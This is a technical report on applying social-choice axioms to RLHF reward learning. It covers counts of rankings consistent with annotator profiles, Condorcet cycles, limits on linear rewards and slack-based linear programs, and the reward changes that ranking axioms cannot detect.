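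For larger panels, *Better upper bounds on the Füredi-Hajnal limits of permutations* (2016) quotes a result of Graham Brightwell. Almost every partial order that takes n rankings to generate has at least

(m^(1−1/n) / e²)^m

linear extensions, where e is about 2.718. The total m! grows roughly like (m/e)^m, so on a logarithmic scale, n random annotators settle at most about 1/n of the ranking when m is very large (own inference). That is about half for two people and a tenth for ten.

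For two people, the exponent in Brightwell's bound cannot be improved. McDiarmid and colleagues note that a partial order has at most w^m linear extensions if its largest set of mutually undecided options has w members. For two random rankings of many options, w is close to 2√m, which gives an upper bound of about (2√m)^m (own inference). Brightwell's bound is useless for short lists, such as the four or ten responses to each prompt in a dataset, because with two people it falls below one ranking whenever there are fewer than 55 options.

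### Checking is easy, counting is hard

A developer can quickly check whether a reward function passes Pareto efficiency for a given profile by going through the unanimous pairs. Counting the rankings that pass is much harder. Brightwell and Winkler proved in 1991 that counting linear extensions is #P-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Computer scientists generally believe no such method exists. *Counting linear extensions of restricted posets* (2018) proves that the problem stays #P-complete for partial orders of dimension two, the ones that two rankings can generate, so exact counting is hard even for a panel of two.

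The best exact counting methods take exponential time. The standard one builds a ranking up from one end and counts the ways to reach each permissible set of placed options, which takes about 2^m steps for m options. *Counting Linear Extensions Faster than 2ⁿ* (2026) reduces this to about 1.791^m for every partial order, settling a question open since 2013. For 50 options, that is about 250 times fewer steps, ignoring smaller factors (own arithmetic).

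In practice a developer could estimate the count instead. The survey *Linear extensions of finite posets* (2023) describes the close relation between approximate counting and drawing linear extensions at random, and mentions an algorithm by Huber that samples them perfectly. The developer could also use such samples to estimate how often a given response comes first among the remaining rankings, which the count alone would not show.

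### How often is there a Condorcet winner?

Under impartial culture, the probability that no Condorcet winner exists rises with the number of options.

| Options | No winner, three people | No winner, very many people |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 25.1% |
| 10 | 32.4% | 48.9% |

These figures were calculated for this report, and those for three people match the published ones for three and four options. The calculation for three people uses the fact that an option is the Condorcet winner exactly when no two people rank the same other option above it. With 10 options and three people, Condorcet consistency removes 90% of the rankings in about two thirds of profiles and none in the other third.

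Liu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of annotators n of at least three, the probability of a winner falls roughly as m^(1−n/⌈n/2⌉) as the number of responses m grows. This ignores logarithmic factors, and ⌈n/2⌉ is n/2 rounded up. The rate is 1/√m for three annotators and approaches 1/m as n increases. Their simulations, with 100 to 400 responses, follow the predicted rate. The explicit upper bound in their theorem is too loose for practical use, since with three annotators it is still above 1 at a million responses (own calculation). A direct approximation for three annotators is 2.78/√m, or about a 9% chance of a winner with 1,000 responses (own derivation).

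### Do cycles become certain with more people or more responses?

Liu and colleagues also prove that, if there are no ties, a reward function can agree with every majority exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. They show that under impartial culture with at least three annotators, a cycle occurs with probability at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂m), where m is the number of responses and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

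In this theorem, a cycle becomes certain exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Two later papers describe it incorrectly. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) attributes the convergence to a growing annotator pool, and *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the rate as polynomial.

With three options, the probability of a cycle approaches only 8.8% as more people vote, so the number of options must also grow for a cycle to become nearly certain. Adding options has a stronger effect than adding voters. Suppose three people rank 99 options at random, and we split the options into 33 separate triples. Each triple contains a cycle with probability 1/18, independently of the others. The chance that no triple contains one is (17/18)^33, or about 15%, so at least about 85% of profiles contain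 a cycle. With 300 options, this lower bound rises to about 99.7% (own derivation).

The theorem also covers some cases in which people tend to prefer the same responses. In the Luce model, each person builds a ranking from the top, choosing the next response with a probability proportional to its weight. Liu and colleagues show that cycles still become certain as responses are added, if all the weights stay between two fixed positive limits. Under this condition, a longer list must contain more and more responses of nearly equal weight. That is plausible when a developer samples thousands of responses from one language model, but not when a few responses are far better than the rest.

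Adding annotators has the opposite effect in this model. For a fixed list of options with different weights, the share of people who prefer a to b approaches a's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. The majority then orders the options by weight, and the probability of a cycle falls to zero (own inference). So when annotators share even a slight leaning, the theorem is not a reason to avoid large annotator pools, since large pools make cycles unlikely.

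The result's importance also depends on how many responses the developer wants to rank. In the standard procedure, people compare only two responses to each prompt, and two options cannot form a cycle. But the reward function scores every response the model might produce, and the theorem concerns rankings of that much larger set.

Some cycles are more serious than others. If 501 out of 1,000 people support each of a cycle's three majorities, a few changed votes could remove the cycle. Dong and colleagues therefore count only cycles in which every majority exceeds one half by at least a chosen margin.

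### Random profiles exaggerate disagreement

People usually prefer a correct answer to gibberish, so real profiles should contain more unanimous pairs and fewer cycles than under impartial culture. The figures also depend on how disagreement is generated. Liu and colleagues find by simulation that about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three options produce a cycle, compared with 8.8% for a large population under impartial culture.

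Some evidence on unanimity comes from the Habermas Machine dataset, which Nasipuri and colleagues use. In each of its 2,710 elections, five people rank four statements that a language model wrote about a topic for deliberation. Nasipuri and colleagues do not report the share of unanimous pairs, but it can be calculated from their error rates. Their linear Bradley–Terry model reversed 2.24% of the unanimous pairs, 22.71% of the other majority pairs and 17.51% of both groups combined. These rates imply that about 25% of the pairs were unanimous, and the error rates of the two other methods they tested imply 25% and 26% (own calculation). The true share is probably slightly lower, because they had dropped some majority pairs to break cycles.

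If five people ranked at random, only 6% of pairs would be unanimous, so the objection is right about this dataset. Here a quarter of the six pairs are unanimous, or about 1.5 per election. One unanimous pair leaves 12 of the 24 rankings, and two leave six or eight. Pareto efficiency therefore rules out a noticeable share of the rankings, but it usually leaves several. This is a single dataset about political and social questions, and panels that judge computer code or factual answers may agree more.

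Suppose each person independently prefers the more popular option in a pair with probability p. Then n people are unanimous with probability pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting p = 0.76 reproduces the 25% in the Habermas Machine data. This p is different from the rate at which two annotators agree, which is p² + (1 − p)². If p is 0.75, two annotators agree 62.5% of the time, and they agree 75% of the time if p is about 0.85. The table gives the probability that a pair is unanimous (own calculation).

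| People | Random rankings | p = 0.75 | Two annotators agree 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 44% | 63% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 24% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 5.6% | 21% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 0.3% | 4.2% |

With 10 people and 10 options, p = 0.75 gives an average of 2.5 unanimous pairs instead of 0.09. With 20 people, the average falls to 0.14. This much agreement makes Pareto efficiency useful for somewhat larger panels, but unanimous pairs still quickly become rare as more people join.

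The table assumes that every pair is equally controversial, which is unrealistic. If everyone instead agreed on half the pairs and split evenly on the rest, the average p would still be 0.75, but about half the pairs would remain unanimous however many people voted (own calculation). Pareto efficiency could then keep excluding reward functions that get obvious comparisons wrong, unless occasional labelling mistakes broke the unanimity.

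Many preference datasets cannot show how often this happens because at most one person usually labels each comparison, as Xiao and colleagues report. Their version of Pareto efficiency applies whenever all existing comparisons of a pair agree. A single label always meets that condition, so every pair with one label counts as unanimous, however much people would have disagreed. If the labels contain a cycle, no ranking can satisfy this version of the axiom (own inference).

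When annotators tend to prefer the same options, adding more of them makes Pareto efficiency rule out fewer rankings and the majority axioms rule out more. Suppose 1,000 independent annotators each have probability p = 0.75 of preferring the more popular option in any pair. The chance that they all agree on a given pair is about 10^−125, and the chance that the majority fails to prefer the more popular option is below 10^−54 (own calculation). If the more popular options across all pairs form a consistent order, Pareto efficiency will almost certainly leave all 3,628,800 rankings of 10 options, and pairwise majority consistency will leave one.

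## How much smaller is the set when rewards must be computed from features?

So far, the reward function could give any number to any option. A real reward model must also score responses that nobody has ranked, so it computes the reward from features of the response. Ge and colleagues study the simplest case and call it linear social choice. Each option c has a feature vector x_c, a list of d numbers, and a parameter vector θ contains one weight per feature. The reward is the weighted sum

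r(c) = ⟨θ, x_c⟩ = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d.

For a language model, the features can be the inputs to the network's final layer, and θ can be that layer's weights. Ge and colleagues note that this description holds if the rest of the network stays fixed.

Choosing a reward now means choosing θ. Options a and b have equal rewards when θ is perpendicular to x_a − x_b. These θ form a hyperplane (a line through the origin if there are two features, a plane if there are three) that separates the θ that score a higher from those that score b higher. A ranking of m options corresponds to one half-space for each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs. If all these half-spaces share a common region, that region is a cone, and every θ inside it produces the ranking. Otherwise, the ranking is infeasible.

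### Counting the feasible rankings

Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, worked out how many of these cones exist. His example was an art judge who ranks paintings by a weighted average of their attributes. For m options with d features in general position, the number of feasible rankings is

Q(m, d) = Q(m − 1, d) + (m − 1) Q(m − 1, d − 1),

starting from Q(2, d) = 2 and Q(m, 1) = 2.

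The formula comes from adding one option at a time. The new option creates m − 1 hyperplanes, one for its tie with each earlier option. Each hyperplane has d − 1 dimensions, and ties among the earlier options divide it into Q(m − 1, d − 1) pieces. Each piece cuts an existing cone in two. The new hyperplanes never cross inside an existing cone, because if the new option ties with both a and b, then a and b tie with each other, which happens only on a boundary between cones.

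With 10 options and three features, Q(10, 3) = Q(9, 3) + 9 × Q(9, 2) = 1,094 + 9 × 72 = 1,742. That is about one in 2,083 of the 3,628,800 rankings.

| Features | Feasible rankings of 10 options | Share of all rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.00006% |
| 2 | 90 | 0.0025% |
| 3 | 1,742 | 0.048% |
| 4 | 18,990 | 0.52% |
| 5 | 128,288 | 3.5% |
| 7 | 1,575,648 | 43% |
| 9 | 3,628,800 | 100% |

(Calculated from Cover's formula.)

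Condorcet consistency leaves one ranking in ten, so limiting the reward to three features excludes far more rankings than that axiom does. This limit doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, and the same 1,742 rankings would be feasible if every annotator held the opposite views.

Every ranking becomes feasible once d is at least m − 1. Cover also shows that the share of feasible rankings equals the probability of getting at most d − 1 tails when tossing m − 2 coins that land heads with probability 1/3, 1/4 and so on down to 1/m. Since most of these coins nearly always land tails, d has to be close to m before a large share of rankings is feasible. With 1,000 options, it takes about 993 features to make half of them feasible (own calculation).

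Cover defines general position as no three options lying on a line, no four on a plane, and so on up to the number of dimensions. This condition is slightly too weak for the formula to hold. The corners of a square satisfy it but have eight feasible rankings, not the 12 the formula gives, because opposite sides are parallel and the ties along them occur at the same θ (own observation). Yes-or-no features, such as whether a response cites a source, put options at the corners of a cube, so the formula overstates their count too. *Ordering points by linear functionals* (2002) gives upper and lower bounds for any arrangement of points.

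### One set of weights for many prompts

A reward model can normally rank four responses to one prompt in all 24 ways when each response is described by several hundred features. The restriction comes from using the same parameters θ for every prompt.

Cover's count extends to comparisons made only between responses to the same prompt. Suppose K prompts have four responses each, with generic features. Each prompt contributes three coins, which land tails with probability 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and we remove one fair coin from the total. The share of the 24^K combinations of rankings that some single θ can produce is again the chance of at most d − 1 tails (own derivation). With 768 features, about half the combinations are feasible for 400 prompts, but fewer than one in 10^20 are for 500. A combination is infeasible if every θ gets at least one pair wrong, so a linear reward may still get nearly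 every pair right.

### The Pareto cone

Whenever everyone prefers a to b, Pareto efficiency requires θ to lie in the half-space that ranks a above b. The parameter vectors that satisfy all these conditions form another cone, the Pareto cone, which can contain the cones of many rankings. Ge and colleagues assume that each person i ranks the options by their own parameter vector θᵢ. Each θᵢ then lies in the Pareto cone, so the cone is never empty, but Bradley–Terry training can still produce a θ outside it.

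The fewer the options, the fewer the unanimous pairs and the wider the cone. Consider the other extreme, where the options are so varied that every feature direction can be compared: for any change v in the features, some pair of options differs by a positive multiple of v. If the people all strictly favour at least one such change, the Pareto cone consists exactly of the non-negative combinations of their own parameter vectors,

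θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero.

Any such combination satisfies Pareto efficiency, because a change v that raises every person's reward also raises the weighted sum of their rewards. Conversely, if θ is not such a combination, then by Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, some change v lowers the reward under θ but lowers nobody's own reward. Some people might be indifferent to v, but if we tilt it slightly towards a change that everyone strictly favours, everyone strictly prefers it while the reward under θ still falls. This violates Pareto efficiency (own derivation). The result is close to John Harsanyi's theorem in welfare economics.

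Suppose responses have two features, accuracy and brevity. One person weights them (3, 1) and another (1, 3). The Pareto cone is the wedge between these two vectors, which covers about 15% of all directions. The reward (1, 0), which counts only accuracy, is outside it. If one response is one unit less accurate than another but four units briefer, both people prefer it, by 1 and 11 units of reward respectively, but the accuracy-only reward ranks it lower (own example).

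With three people and 768 features, the non-negative combinations have only three dimensions, while the Pareto cone for a finite list of options still has all 768. So when there are fewer people than features, Pareto efficiency reduces the dimension of the admissible set only if the axiom applies to an unlimited range of possible responses (own inference).

### How likely are people to agree on any direction?

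If there is no change in the features that everyone favours, no pair of options can be unanimous, and Pareto efficiency excludes nothing. A theorem from geometry gives the probability of this for random people. Everyone favours the change v when all the θᵢ lie on the same side of the hyperplane perpendicular to v. Wendel (1962), in *A Problem in Geometric Probability*, calculated the chance that n random points on a sphere in d dimensions all lie in some hemisphere:

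p = 2^(1−n) × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

The application to people's parameter vectors is this report's own, and it assumes that the vectors are independent draws from a continuous distribution symmetric about the origin, so a person is as likely to hold θ as −θ. *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere* (Cover and Efron, 1967) also gives the average size of the cone that random vectors span when they all lie in one half-space. If every feature direction can be compared, that cone is the Pareto cone. The table shows both results for 10 features.

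| People | Chance that all favour some change | Average share of directions in the Pareto cone, if they do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 91% | 6.7% |
| 20 | 50% | 17.6% |
| 30 | 3.1% | 30.4% |
| 40 | 0.05% | 36.2% |

(Own calculation.)

The chance that everyone favours some common direction is exactly one half when there are twice as many people as features. With 768 features, that is 1,536 people. But people who favour a common direction may still not agree on any actual pair of responses. Ten people who rank 10 options at random usually have no unanimous pair, even if they would all agree on some hypothetical pair.

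Symmetry is the least plausible assumption here, because it implies that as many people favour incoherent text as dislike it. If everyone gives coherence a positive weight, then however many people there are, they all prefer the more coherent of two texts whose other features are the same. Wendel's formula therefore fits contested features much better than basic quality.

### When no linear reward satisfies the axioms

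The Pareto-admissible set can be empty if we don't assume that each person's ranking is feasible. For example, suppose the only feature of three responses is length, with values 0, 1 and 2. If everyone likes the medium one best, Pareto efficiency requires it to score higher than the other two, but a linear reward always gives its highest score to the shortest or longest response.

Nasipuri and colleagues give an exact test for such conflicts, based on Gordan's theorem. A linear reward can satisfy all the required pairs if and only if no set of non-negative weights, other than all zeros, makes the weighted sum of the feature differences x_a − x_b equal zero. In the length example, the differences are 1 − 0 = 1 and 1 − 2 = −1, which sum to zero with equal weights. To satisfy both pairs, θ and −θ would both have to be positive, which is impossible. If the options are in general position and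 there are at most d + 1 of them, no such weights exist, so a linear reward can always satisfy the required pairs.

A developer can remove the conflict by adding features. With squared length as a second feature, a reward can peak at medium length, and all six rankings become feasible. Cover shows more generally that ranking options by their distance from an ideal point is equivalent to adding one feature. For 10 options in three dimensions, the extra feature raises the number of feasible rankings from 1,742 to 18,990.

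The arrangement of the options can matter as much as the number of features. Cover compares four points that form a quadrangle with four where one lies inside the triangle formed by the others. Both arrangements have 12 feasible rankings, but no linear reward can rank the inner point first or last. In Profile 2, everyone ranks d last and a is the Condorcet winner, so a linear reward could not rank d last if d were the inner point, or a first if a were.

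| Option inside the triangle | Rankings that satisfy Pareto efficiency | And Condorcet consistency |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 0 |
| b | 4 | 2 |
| c | 4 | 2 |
| d | 0 | 0 |
| No restriction on the reward | 6 | 2 |

(Own calculation.)

The people and their rankings are the same in every row. The majority's favourite, a, cannot come first when it is the inner option, and d, which everyone likes least, cannot come last when it is the inner one.

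Even when every person's ranking is feasible, there may be no linear reward that satisfies Condorcet consistency. Ge and colleagues construct an example with seven options in three dimensions. Six lie one unit from the origin, one in each direction along each axis, and the seventh is a compromise at (1/4, 1/4, 1/4). Each of three voters cares mainly about a different feature, so each ranks the option at the positive end of that axis first and the compromise second. The compromise beats every other option by at least two votes to one. But its reward is a quarter of the sum of the three weights, which is at most three quarters of the largest absolute weight. One of the six outer options always has a reward equal to that largest absolute weight, so no θ ranks the compromise first, as Condorcet consistency requires. Pairwise majority consistency, as Ge and colleagues define it, doesn't apply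 here because the majority's ranking isn't feasible.

They use a larger version of this example, with nine options and five voters, to prove that any method that uses only the winner of each pairwise vote must sometimes violate Pareto efficiency under linear rewards. Since no θ can put the Condorcet winner first, the method has to rank another option above it. Whichever option that is, there is a profile with the same majorities in which all five voters prefer the Condorcet winner to it.

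### Measuring the shortfall with slack

Nasipuri and colleagues measure how far a linear reward must bend to satisfy the axioms. They add a separate correction, called slack, to each option's reward:

r(c) = ⟨θ, x_c⟩ + ε_c.

With enough slack, any ranking is possible. The method therefore finds the smallest total slack, the sum of |ε_c| over all options, that puts a above b by at least a margin η for every required pair. It keeps each weight in θ between −1 and 1, because otherwise a developer could meet any margin on the pairs that θ already ranks correctly by multiplying θ by a large number. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently.

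The required pairs include all unanimous pairs and as many majority pairs as possible. LP1, an early version of the program, drops every non-unanimous majority pair if there is any Condorcet cycle, and can then fail Condorcet consistency. LP2 orders the options by how many pairwise votes they lose and drops only the majority pairs that contradict this order. This keeps every unanimous pair, because if everyone prefers a to b, any option that beats a also beats b, so a has fewer losses. A Condorcet winner has no losses, so it comes first. The reward with slack therefore satisfies Pareto efficiency, Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency on every profile, even when no linear reward could. Ge and colleagues' method, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto, returns nothing if the Pareto cone is empty.

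For m options, Nasipuri and colleagues prove that LP2 never needs more total slack than η⌊m²/4⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The total therefore stays below a constant if η is at most about 1/m². The proof sets θ to zero, which removes the features, and uses slack alone to space the options η apart in the desired order. The bound therefore holds however badly the features fit, and a small total may only reflect a small η. The useful figure is the total slack divided by η. In the length example, if everyone ranks the medium response first, the long one second and the short one last, the minimum total slack is exactly 1.5η for small η (own calculation).

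Positive slack also doesn't prove that a linear reward fails. Nasipuri and colleagues show that when a linear reward can satisfy every required pair, the slack is zero only if η is at most the largest margin a linear reward can achieve with weights between −1 and 1. To show that their upper bound on the slack is nearly the best possible, they use an example where the options have nearly identical features and all voters agree. No permitted θ can then separate any pair by more than η/2, so the slack is at least half that bound. But a linear reward might still rank the options correctly, with gaps smaller than η (own inference).

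### A linear reward for new responses

Slack applies only to particular options, so a developer has only θ for responses that nobody has ranked. LP2 can return a poor θ because it minimises total slack, not the number of pairs that θ misorders. In one example, a single voter ranks four options with features −3, −2, −1 and 60. With η = 1, LP2 returns a slightly negative θ that reverses four of the six pairs, while any positive θ would reverse only two.

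For each required pair, LP3 measures how far ⟨θ, x_a − x_b⟩ falls short of η, and adds λ times the total shortfall as a penalty to the quantity it minimises. In the example, setting λ = 30 makes θ positive and reduces the reversed pairs to two, but raises total slack from 3.03 to 4.95. LP3 is an approximation, because counting the reversed pairs exactly would need an integer program, which is much harder to solve. However large λ is, the total slack is at most (η + Δ√d)⌊m²/4⌋, where Δ is the greatest distance between the feature vectors of any required pair.

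Nasipuri and colleagues first tested the methods on synthetic profiles with 11 voters, 50 options and 25 random features. The voters' rankings varied around a reference ranking that a linear reward could produce. LP3's linear part had the fewest violations at every level of disagreement, and its advantage over linear Bradley–Terry training grew as the voters disagreed more. With six options and five features, neither LP2 nor LP3 had any violations, as the theory predicts.

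The next experiment used the Habermas Machine rankings. Each trial combined 500 elections, with 2,000 statements in total and 768 features per statement from a sentence-embedding model. LP3's linear part reversed 1.39% of the required pairs, LP2's reversed 1.59%, and linear Bradley–Terry training reversed 17.51%. The paper reports LP3's improvement over Bradley–Terry as a 16.12% reduction, but this is the difference in percentage points, and the relative reduction is 92%. Among unanimous pairs, violations fell from 2.24% to 0.44%.

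With η set at 0.00001, total slack for LP2 was 0.00207. Without the features, 500 separate elections of four statements would have required total slack of up to 0.02, so the slack with features was roughly 90% below that maximum (own calculation).

These are good results, but Nasipuri and colleagues measured violations on the rankings they used for fitting and reported no test on unseen ones. With 768 adjustable weights and only 500 elections, a linear reward can fit a great deal by chance. Their additional runs, which compress the statements into fewer features, suggest that this affects the results.

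| Features per election | Elections | All violations: LP3 | All violations: Bradley–Terry | Pareto violations: LP3 | Pareto violations: Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100 | 27.95% | 31.30% | 13.69% | 14.93% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 22.76% | 27.96% | 9.97% | 11.13% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 20.60% | 23.91% | 8.04% | 6.29% |
| 1 | 100 | 14.51% | 23.37% | 5.91% | 5.70% |
| 1 | 500 | 13.31% | 20.50% | 5.07% | 3.34% |
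| 1.54 | 500 | 1.39% | 17.51% | 0.44% | 2.24% |

LP3's violation rate closely follows the number of features per election. At one feature per election, the rate is about 14% with either 100 or 500 features. We would expect this if much of the improvement comes from having more weights to adjust, though compression also discards information about the statements. Either way, the 1.39% does not estimate how often LP3's reward would contradict people's preferences about new statements.

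Part of the gap could also come from limits on how the Bradley–Terry baseline was fitted. Nasipuri and colleagues stopped its optimiser after at most 100 iterations, which may have left the fit incomplete, and kept its weights between −1 and 1. The paper does not separate these effects.

For Pareto efficiency alone, LP3 isn't consistently better than linear Bradley–Terry training, which had fewer violations in five of the eight runs with compressed features, including every compressed run with 500 elections. This is likely because Bradley–Terry training takes into account the size of each majority. A 5–0 result affects θ more than a 3–2 result, while LP3 gives both the same weight. If LP3 breaks cycles by counting pairwise losses, its θ depends only on who wins each pairwise vote. By Ge and colleagues' theorem, its linear part must then violate Pareto efficiency on some profiles where another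 linear reward would satisfy it (own inference).

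## Which changes to a reward can the axioms not detect?

Requiring a reward to be a weighted sum of features reduces the number of possible rankings, but infinitely many rewards still produce each ranking. For example, the rewards (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1.9, 0) rank three options in the same order, so they satisfy the same axioms among those above. A language model trained on one would still behave noticeably differently from a model trained on the other.

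### Why rewards with the same ranking get the same result

All the axioms above depend on a reward only through the ranking it induces. On a fixed profile, that ranking is therefore enough to compute whether the reward passes or fails an axiom. By the test that Skalse and colleagues use to compare data sources, two rewards with the same ranking must then pass or fail together, so the axiom cannot exclude a change that preserves the ranking (own derivation). The same holds for any combination of such axioms.

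The same argument applies to the set of rewards that fit the data. Noisy comparisons of every pair of options determine the ranking, because under the Bradley–Terry model the option with the higher reward wins more than half the time. All rewards in this identified set therefore rank the options alike, so either all satisfy the axioms or all violate them (own derivation). A developer with unlimited comparisons can use the axioms to rule out every reward that fits, but not to choose among those rewards.

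The axioms can rule out more of the rewards that fit the data when the data are demonstrations instead of pairwise comparisons. Two rewards that lead to the same noisy policy can rank trajectories differently, so an axiom about trajectories can exclude one and keep the other.

The argument does not apply to an axiom about the reward values themselves. Halpern and colleagues describe one for the method that learns the reward, called robustness to approximate clones. If someone adds a near-copy of a response, the method should give the two responses nearly the same reward and barely change the other rewards. A ranking does not show whether two rewards are nearly equal. But even this axiom cannot detect a change of scale. It requires the differences to shrink towards zero as the copy becomes more exact, and they still do if every reward is multiplied by ten (own inference).

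### Seven changes and their effects

The table compares seven ways of changing a reward. An option is a response to a prompt or a whole trajectory. We assume unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known noise level. A lottery is a gamble over options, and lotteries are ranked by expected reward. "New dynamics" means that actions lead to the next states with different probabilities than in training, but the discount rate is unchanged. The last column describes a policy that maximises expected return without a KL penalty.

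| Change to the reward | Do comparisons leave it open? | Can the axioms exclude it? | Best option | KL-regularised policy | Choices between lotteries | Behaviour under new dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant for each prompt | Yes | No | Same | Same | Same within a prompt | Can change if responses affect later prompts |
| Multiplying by a positive constant | No | No | Same | Changes | Same | Same |
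| Any other increasing transformation | No | No | Same | Changes | Can change | Can change |
| Potential shaping, equal potential at start states | Yes | No | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Potential shaping, unequal potential at start states | No | Yes | Can change | Same | Can change | Same |
| S′-redistribution | No | Yes, if it reorders trajectories | Can change | Same | Can change | Can change |
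| New values for options nobody compared | Yes | No, if nobody's ranking of them is known | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |

(The entries combine the results of Skalse and colleagues with own derivations.)

Some of the "No" entries in the first column depend on the noise model. If the noise level is unknown, comparisons also can't determine the reward's scale. If people never make mistakes, comparisons of single responses can't distinguish a reward from any increasing transformation of it.

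The increasing transformations in the table apply to an option's total reward. Applying one to each step's reward instead can reorder trajectories. With γ = 0.9, a trajectory with two steps worth 2 each has a return of 3.8, while one with a step worth 3 followed by a step worth 0 has a return of 3. Squaring each step's reward changes these returns to 7.6 and 9 (own arithmetic). If everyone prefers the first trajectory, the squared reward violates Pareto efficiency.

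Adding a constant to the reward of every reply to a given prompt doesn't affect a policy that answers one prompt at a time, but it can change which policy is best over a whole conversation. A prompt can include the conversation so far, as Halpern and colleagues note, and an earlier reply then affects which prompt comes next. Suppose a polite first reply has a reward of 1 and a rude one 0, and the best reply to the user's next message has a reward of 1 either way. The total is 2 if the first reply is polite and 1 if it is rude. Adding 3 to the reward of every reply to an angry user doesn't change any comparison between replies to the same message. But if rudeness makes users angry, it raises the total after a rude first reply to 4, and a model trained to maximise the total over a conversation would learn to be rude (own example).

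The axioms can also exclude a change that does not affect behaviour. Suppose everyone prefers a trajectory that starts in state A and has a return of 5 to one that starts in state B and has a return of 4. Potential shaping with Φ(A) = 3 and Φ(B) = 0 reduces the first return to 2 and leaves the second at 4, so the shaped reward violates Pareto efficiency. But an agent cannot choose where it starts, so it would act the same way under either reward (own example). *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves that, over an infinite horizon, potential shaping preserves the order of trajectory distributions if and only if they have the same distribution of start states. A developer can avoid this problem by applying the axioms only to trajectories with the same start state.

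### The same ranking can produce different policies

An increasing transformation turns the rewards (2, 1, 0) into (2, 1.9, 0). Suppose the base policy gives each of the three options the same probability and β = 1. Under (2, 1, 0), the KL-regularised policy weights the options by e² = 7.39, e¹ = 2.72 and e⁰ = 1. Dividing each weight by the total, 11.11, gives the probabilities in the table (own arithmetic).

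| Reward | Best option | Middle option | Worst option |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| (2, 1.9, 0) | 49.0% | 44.4% | 6.6% |

The model trained on (2, 1.9, 0) gives the middle option nearly twice as often. If that option is a bland but acceptable answer, users would notice the difference.

A developer can cancel a change of scale by adjusting β, since doubling every reward and halving β gives the same policy. But no adjustment of β makes (2, 1.9, 0) give the same policy as (2, 1, 0). Under (2, 1, 0), the ratio of the best option's probability to the middle option's always equals the ratio of the middle option's to the worst's. Under (2, 1.9, 0), these two ratios differ for every positive β.

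A hundred noisy comparisons of the best and middle options would usually be enough to distinguish the two rewards, because the best option wins 73.1% of the time under (2, 1, 0) and 52.5% under (2, 1.9, 0) (own calculation). But Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments replace the individual labels on each pair with the majority's choice before training. Given enough votes on each pair, both rewards would then produce the same labels, and the developer would lose information that the axioms cannot replace.

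The gaps between rewards also affect training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) distinguishes a reward model's accuracy from its reward variance. Accuracy depends only on how the model ranks responses, while reward variance measures how much its rewards differ across the responses that the current policy is likely to give. The paper's theory builds on a link between this variance and the gradient that training follows. Multiplying every reward by 0.1 reduces the variance by 99% but doesn't change the accuracy or which axioms hold.

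### The same ranking can favour different gambles

A coin flip between the best and worst options has an expected reward of 1 under both rewards. The middle option is as good as the coin flip under (2, 1, 0) and much better under (2, 1.9, 0). If the gamble instead gives the best option with probability 60%, its expected reward is 1.2, so it is better than the middle option under (2, 1, 0) but worse under (2, 1.9, 0). The same reversal occurs whenever that probability is between 50% and 95% (own arithmetic).

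This matters whenever an agent's actions have uncertain results, because choosing an action then means choosing a lottery. Axioms about rankings therefore have the same limitation as noiseless comparisons. A reward can rank every outcome as everyone does and still lead an agent to take gambles that everyone would refuse.

For example, suppose an agent can leave a patient's treatment unchanged or try a new drug that has a 60% chance of curing the patient and a 40% chance of killing them. Everyone ranks the cure first, no change second and death last, and would refuse the drug. The reward (2, 1, 0) ranks the outcomes correctly but favours the drug, which has an expected reward of 1.2 compared with 1 for no change (own example).

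### When the environment changes

S′-redistribution moves reward between an action's possible next states while preserving the action's expected reward. This is harmless in the environment where the reward was learned, but it can be very harmful in other environments. Skalse and colleagues prove this in a theorem about transfer, which means using a reward learned in one environment to train an agent for another.

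Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the transition probabilities in the first and second environments. Choose any reward R₁ and any number L(s, a) for each state and action. By the theorem, some reward R₂ differs from R₁ only by S′-redistribution under τ₁, yet has an expected reward of exactly L(s, a) under τ₂ for every state and action where the two environments differ. If the data cannot reveal S′-redistribution, they cannot distinguish R₁ from R₂, so the learned reward can assign any expected values to the actions whose consequences have changed.

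The proof solves two linear equations for each such action. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability in training, and the true rewards are 4 for A and 0 for B. In the new environment, the probability of A rises to 60%, so the action's true expected reward rises from 2 to 2.4. A learned reward of x for A and y for B fits the training data whenever

0.5x + 0.5y = 2.

To make the action look terrible in the new environment, with an expected reward of −100, we also need

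0.6x + 0.4y = −100.

The solution is x = −508 and y = 512 (own example). Two such equations always have a solution if the probabilities differ, even with more than two possible next states, because two different lists of probabilities that each sum to 1 can't be multiples of each other.

Pareto efficiency excludes this reward, −508 for A and 512 for B, if everyone prefers ending in A to ending in B. But a reward of 492 for A and −488 for B preserves everyone's order, fits the training data just as well, and gives the action an expected reward of 100 in the new environment. An agent using it would choose the action over an alternative that is really worth 50. In this example, Pareto efficiency rules out every expected reward of 2 or less in the new environment but sets no upper limit, so the error can still be arbitrarily large (own derivation).

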